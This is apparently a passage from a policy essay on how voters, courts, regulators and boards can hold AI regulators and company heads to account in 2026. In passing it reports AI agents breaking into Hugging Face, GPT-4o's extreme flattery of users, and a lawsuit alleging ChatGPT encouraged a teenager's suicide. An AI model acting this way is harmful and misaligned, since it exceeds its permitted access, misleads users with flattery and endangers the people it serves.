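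Few people blamed the government, but 61 percent wanted stricter regulation of AI testing and 64 percent wanted companies to be legally liable for the damage. Only 24 percent favored leaving the industry to regulate itself. These answers are consistent if people see regulation as something the government should do next, not something it has already failed to do. If so, a government that had ignored warnings about AI testing might lose few votes after an accident, because voters would be angry at the company and ask the same government for a remedy.

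People may assign blame differently for other harms. In March 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 Americans to rank four parties by their responsibility for harmful AI-generated political content. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports that 12 percent ranked the platform that carried the content as most responsible. The title exaggerates the result, because another 32 percent ranked the platform second. People can hold several parties responsible, and a question that asks only for the most responsible one does not show this.

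Americans are more critical of the government when asked about its record. In the Annenberg survey, 65 percent said it had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *AI Topline*, 2026). CBS News found that two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would make sure people use AI appropriately. Those doubters were especially likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, though general pessimism could explain both answers.

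People can choose "the government" in a survey without knowing which part of it had power over OpenAI's tests. Fifty-two percent of Annenberg's respondents wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI rules, but a state official, California Attorney General Rob Bonta, took OpenAI to court. Californians elect their attorney general separately from their governor, so they can judge Bonta's handling of the case directly. But he filed the suit 13 days after the November election, too late for Californians to consider it when they voted.

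## Who can remove regulators and company heads

Californians can vote out the attorney general who sued OpenAI, but the public can hold the company's chief executive and most regulators to account only through the people who can dismiss them. The public's control therefore depends on what those people would lose by ignoring the public.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) made it much easier for presidents to dismiss regulators. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces about 80 laws on competition and consumer protection. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed a president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these,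 telling them instead that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her 6 to 3 on June 29, 2026. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection for FTC commissioners. Congress had relied on that decision when it designed dozens of other agencies.

Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority opinion partly on accountability. He reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can't carry out every law alone, so officials who enforce laws are using the president's power. The president can't answer for what they do without being able to dismiss them. Roberts applied the argument for clarity of responsibility to agencies, quoting Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".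 With one person in charge, people who dislike the results "know whom to blame—and whom to fire".

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that accountability to the president is only one of the Constitution's values, along with stability and impartial enforcement. She argued that a president who can fire commissioners at will can more easily use an agency to punish enemies and favor allies. She also argued that the FTC already answered to presidents, who named its chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss commissioners who neglected their duties, and that its priorities shifted from one administration to the next.

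Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but shared some of this worry. Congress had given independent agencies the power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought presidents couldn't control the agencies. Presidents now control those powers too, and a company out of favor with the president might escape one agency only to face another.

On the same day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve, which sets US interest rates. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor with a 14-year term, over allegations of mortgage fraud before she took office. The Court voted 5 to 4 to let her stay while she challenged the dismissal. It held that the president must have cause and give her notice and a chance to respond, but did not decide whether the allegations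 were sufficient cause.

The majority justified the exception by pointing to the national banks of the early republic, which also had some independence. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, and accountability does not easily explain the difference. Voters probably notice their mortgage payments more than anything the FTC does, so if presidential control helps them judge officials, it should help most with interest rates.

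Before the ruling, Trump had already fired or tried to fire 20 members at 12 of the 17 full-time boards with removal protections, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence*. Bloomberg Law's *Legal Debate on Agency Independence Matters, Now More Than Ever* reports research showing that these protections once had no practical effect because they only repeated what political norms already required.

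The decision could affect AI in two ways. Sotomayor expects it to reach the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale power markets, including PJM's auctions. If she is right, a president could dismiss the commissioners who approve PJM's rules. Congress also probably can't create an AI commission that writes binding rules and sues companies while protecting its members from dismissal at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that Congress could still restrain such a body in other ways, such as requiring some votes from the minority party before it acts.

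### Would voters hold the president responsible?

Roberts supported the claim about accountability with history and precedent, but whether it is true depends on how voters behave. In *Discounting Accountability*, a law article published in 2018 as *Accountability Claims in Constitutional Law*, Stephanopoulos had already tested similar claims from earlier cases against research on voting. He asks whether voters know what agencies do, judge it, hold the president responsible for it and vote accordingly.

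Few voters seem to know what agencies do. *The New York Times* mentioned most regulatory agencies, including the one that oversees workplace safety, in fewer than 50 articles a year. In 2007, more than 6,000 of its articles mentioned the wars in Iraq or Afghanistan, and almost 9,000 mentioned the economy. Voters who hear about an agency's action tend to judge it by party, and they don't reliably know which agencies the president controls. The newspaper's articles about the Federal Reserve were more likely to mention the president than its articles about the Fish and Wildlife Service, although presidents have far more control over the Fish and Wildlife Service.

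Even voters who knew what had happened, judged it correctly and blamed the right people would probably vote on something else. One analysis that Stephanopoulos cites found that party, ideology and demographics influenced votes in presidential elections from 1972 to 2004, but judgments of the past economy did not. If that is right, votes based on an agency's record must be rare. However, many of the studies described earlier find that the economy matters, so this is the most doubtful step in the argument.

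Some evidence supports Roberts's view. Ruder's *Institutional Design and the Attribution of Presidential Control* compares news coverage of two agencies that enforce the same competition laws. National newspapers were more than twice as likely to mention the president in stories about the Justice Department, which the president controlled, as in stories about the FTC. In an experiment, people who read that an agency was part of the president's administration held the president much more responsible for its actions. Nobody has shown that this changes votes.

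Stephanopoulos concludes that presidential control makes agencies slightly more accountable to voters, and mostly to the few who follow politics closely. The evidence is indirect, because no survey had asked people what they knew about agency decisions. The conclusion may also apply less well to AI than to other subjects. A break-in by an AI company's agents gets far more coverage than a typical safety rule, so more voters might know enough to judge the regulator involved.

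Some voters blame the president even for local taxes, so another defense of the ruling is that control of agencies at least gives the president power to match the blame. Stephanopoulos notes this argument but points out that it differs from the Court's because it relies on voters' mistakes instead of their good judgment.

In *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion*, Feinstein (2024) had nearly 5,400 people each read one of 15 short accounts of an agency's decision and rate how accountable the agency was "to people like you". People who read that the president could appoint the agency's leaders, dismiss them for any reason or review its rules gave it no higher ratings than people who read that it was insulated from the president, and in some versions their ratings tended to be lower. The experiments measured only how accountable an agency seems, so a president's control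 could still improve its conduct without anyone noticing. But the results don't support the ruling's claim that people will know whom to blame.

Even perfectly informed voters could not judge AI regulation separately when they vote for president, because the same vote covers the FTC's work under 80 laws, dozens of other agencies, the economy and any wars. Someone who dislikes how the president's regulators treat AI companies but agrees with the president about taxes and immigration cannot express both opinions with one vote.

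A second-term president can't run again. Trump fired Slaughter early in his second term, so voters who disapproved could not vote him out. In Barro's model, officials behave worst in their last term. Voters can punish the president's party, as they did in November 2026, but the people who lost their seats had no power to dismiss a commissioner. Congress can remove a president, but that takes two-thirds of the Senate, many more seats than Democrats won. A president may still care about a successor or a place in history, but those are weaker incentives than the risk of losing the job.

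### When voters choose the regulator

Some states elect regulators separately, so voters don't have to judge everything with one vote. *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) explains why this could matter. Suppose 70 percent of voters want a commission that is tough on the electric company, but only 2 percent would change their vote for governor over it. If the company's support is worth 3 percent of the vote, a governor gains a net point by appointing commissioners the company likes. In a separate election, the same voters could vote on electricity alone, and a tough candidate could win by 70 to 30.

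A 2000 version of their analysis covered 40 states that did not change how they chose regulators between 1960 and 1997. According to a review by Besley, households in states with elected regulators paid about $60 less a year for electricity at 1992 prices, which is roughly $12 a month today. The comparison adjusted for costs, demographics and economic conditions. But because no state switched, it can't show what happens to prices when a state starts electing its regulators. For example, states where people distrust power companies might both choose elections and push for low prices in other ways.

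Later research is mixed on whether electing regulators affects prices. *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies* (Guerriero, 2006) allowed for the possibility that the same conditions influence both prices and the method of selecting officials. Electing judges still seemed to matter, but electing regulators did not. Estimates for 49 states from 1970 to 1997 show lower rates under elected regulators after a similar adjustment, while some other comparisons show no difference. *Do elections prevent regulatory capture?* looked at electricity and gas prices and decisions on gas rates, and found some evidence that elected commissioners favor residential and industrial customers.

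Elected regulators probably keep prices somewhat lower, but low prices aren't always a sign of good regulation. A commissioner who refuses every price increase may please voters while the company puts off repairs, and the resulting blackouts may come after the commissioner has left.

Ten states elect their utility commissioners, and nine of them had seats on the ballot in 2026, according to Canary Media's *Voters in 9 states will pick the people overseeing their power bills* (2026). After Georgia's voters removed two commissioners, Alabama lawmakers proposed a bill to change their own state's system. The state Senate's leader said it would protect Alabama's elected commission from the "environmental extremists" who had "captured" Georgia's. The bill failed, according to E&E News' *How Georgia supercharged sleepy utility board elections* (2026).

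### Who made the decisions about AI models in 2026

Americans do not elect the regulators of AI models, but the president could already dismiss the head of the department that made the most forceful federal decision about them in 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had stated that the government was not creating a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to one in practice.

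The president could have dismissed the commerce secretary for the order, and Congress could have impeached the secretary. Voters could do neither. Their closest substitute was the congressional election in November, when a vote against the president's party over this decision was also a vote against its candidates on everything else.

Responsibility for the order was unusually clear, as Roberts would want, because one department issued it and the head of that department answers to the president. But voters had little information for judging the order. They would need to know what the government feared, whether the fear was reasonable and what changed before July 1. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of its framework for testing AI models. A president who can be blamed for everything has a reason to withhold such information.

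### Who can dismiss the heads of AI companies

The public has even less power over companies. The table shows who can dismiss the head of each leading American AI developer, and who has power over the people who can do so.

| Company | Who can dismiss its head | Who has power over them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints and can replace the directors |
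| Anthropic | The company's board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to choose a majority of directors, and shareholders, who choose the rest |
| Google DeepMind | Management of its parent company, Alphabet | Alphabet's board, and founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold just over half the votes |
| Meta | The company's board | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who holds about 61 percent of the votes |
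| xAI | The board of SpaceX, which absorbed it in February 2026 | Elon Musk, the chief executive, who holds most of the votes |

Zuckerberg holds 61 percent of the votes at Meta, so he could replace its directors even if every other shareholder voted against him. Musk is similarly secure at SpaceX. The head of Google DeepMind has a boss, but Page and Brin can outvote all of Alphabet's other shareholders.

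Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to give some power to people who don't profit from the company. Anthropic's trustees own no shares in it and choose their own successors, so the public has no part in selecting them. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

### The five days without Sam Altman

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive. Investors such as Microsoft had no vote on the board. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave the public no examples.

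Over the next three days the board named two interim chief executives in turn. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also had money at stake, because the company was planning to let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

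The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, and no shareholder could outvote them. They failed because employees could leave and take most of the company's value with them. The directors' silence made things worse because it left employees and the public without evidence to judge the dismissal. In 2024 a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Helen Toner, a former director, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

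Future directors could learn that they may lose their seats if they dismiss a popular chief executive, a risk voters don't face when they remove a governor. Employees could also turn against a company head who ignored safety and threaten to leave, but those who own shares have a reason to side with whoever makes the shares more valuable.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a reorganization in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business, and in May 2025 it dropped that part of the plan. Under the version it completed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. The foundation owned about 26 percent of the company, and Microsoft owned about 27 percent.

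The Foundation has strong formal power over the company, but when the reorganization took effect, almost the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards. Foundation directors who wanted to replace the company's board would therefore have been removing mostly themselves. The clearest exception was Zico Kolter, the co-founder of Gray Swan, who sat only on the Foundation's board. He chaired its safety committee, which can stop the release of a model. That power could matter more in practice than the power to dismiss Altman, because the committee can use it without threatening anyone's job.

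### Leaving, suing and lobbying

People outside a company can still put pressure on its managers. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organization and complaining to it. Customers can do both, but many people harmed by AI have no service to cancel. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which did not need to be a customer to be harmed.

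Even a large boycott may cost a company less than making the change its customers want. Suppose a company has 50 million subscribers who pay $20 a month, and 1 million of them leave over safety. The company loses $240 million a year, or 2 percent of its subscription revenue. If delaying a new model for more tests would cost $500 million, the company loses less by accepting the cancellations. Free users have even less influence, because answering their questions costs the company money.

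Customers have changed companies' decisions, though not always toward safety. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In spring 2025, OpenAI had reversed an update to GPT-4o because of the model's extreme flattery of users. Customers reward a company for what they like, which may not be good for them or anyone else.

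A better example came in early 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just as the government was breaking with Anthropic over limits on military use. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated that on a single day Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's app at almost four times the usual rate. Within days OpenAI added a clause against intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". But employees in the industry had also objected, and when the usual rate of uninstalls is low, even a large increase can involve a small share of users. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the customers' reaction influenced the company.

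Lawsuits have more often led to changes that protect people. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Within about a week, OpenAI announced parental controls. Character.ai faced a similar suit from October 2024 and said a year later it would stop open-ended conversations between its chatbots and people under 18.

The timing suggests the lawsuits had an effect, but other pressure was growing too. In September 2025 the FTC, which by then had no Democratic commissioners, ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who use companion chatbots. The inquiry came from the kind of agency Stephanopoulos thought few voters could judge, and it shows that a commission under a president's control will sometimes press the industry on something the public cares about.

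The clearest case of political pressure concerned control of OpenAI. The company said it decided to leave its nonprofit in charge after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in the states where it is based and incorporated. Voters elect both attorneys general, so officials whom the public can remove helped preserve the nonprofit's power to remove OpenAI's directors. They had this influence because OpenAI began as a charity. Attorneys general can sue Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI for breaking the law, but none of those companies has a controlling charity for them to protect.
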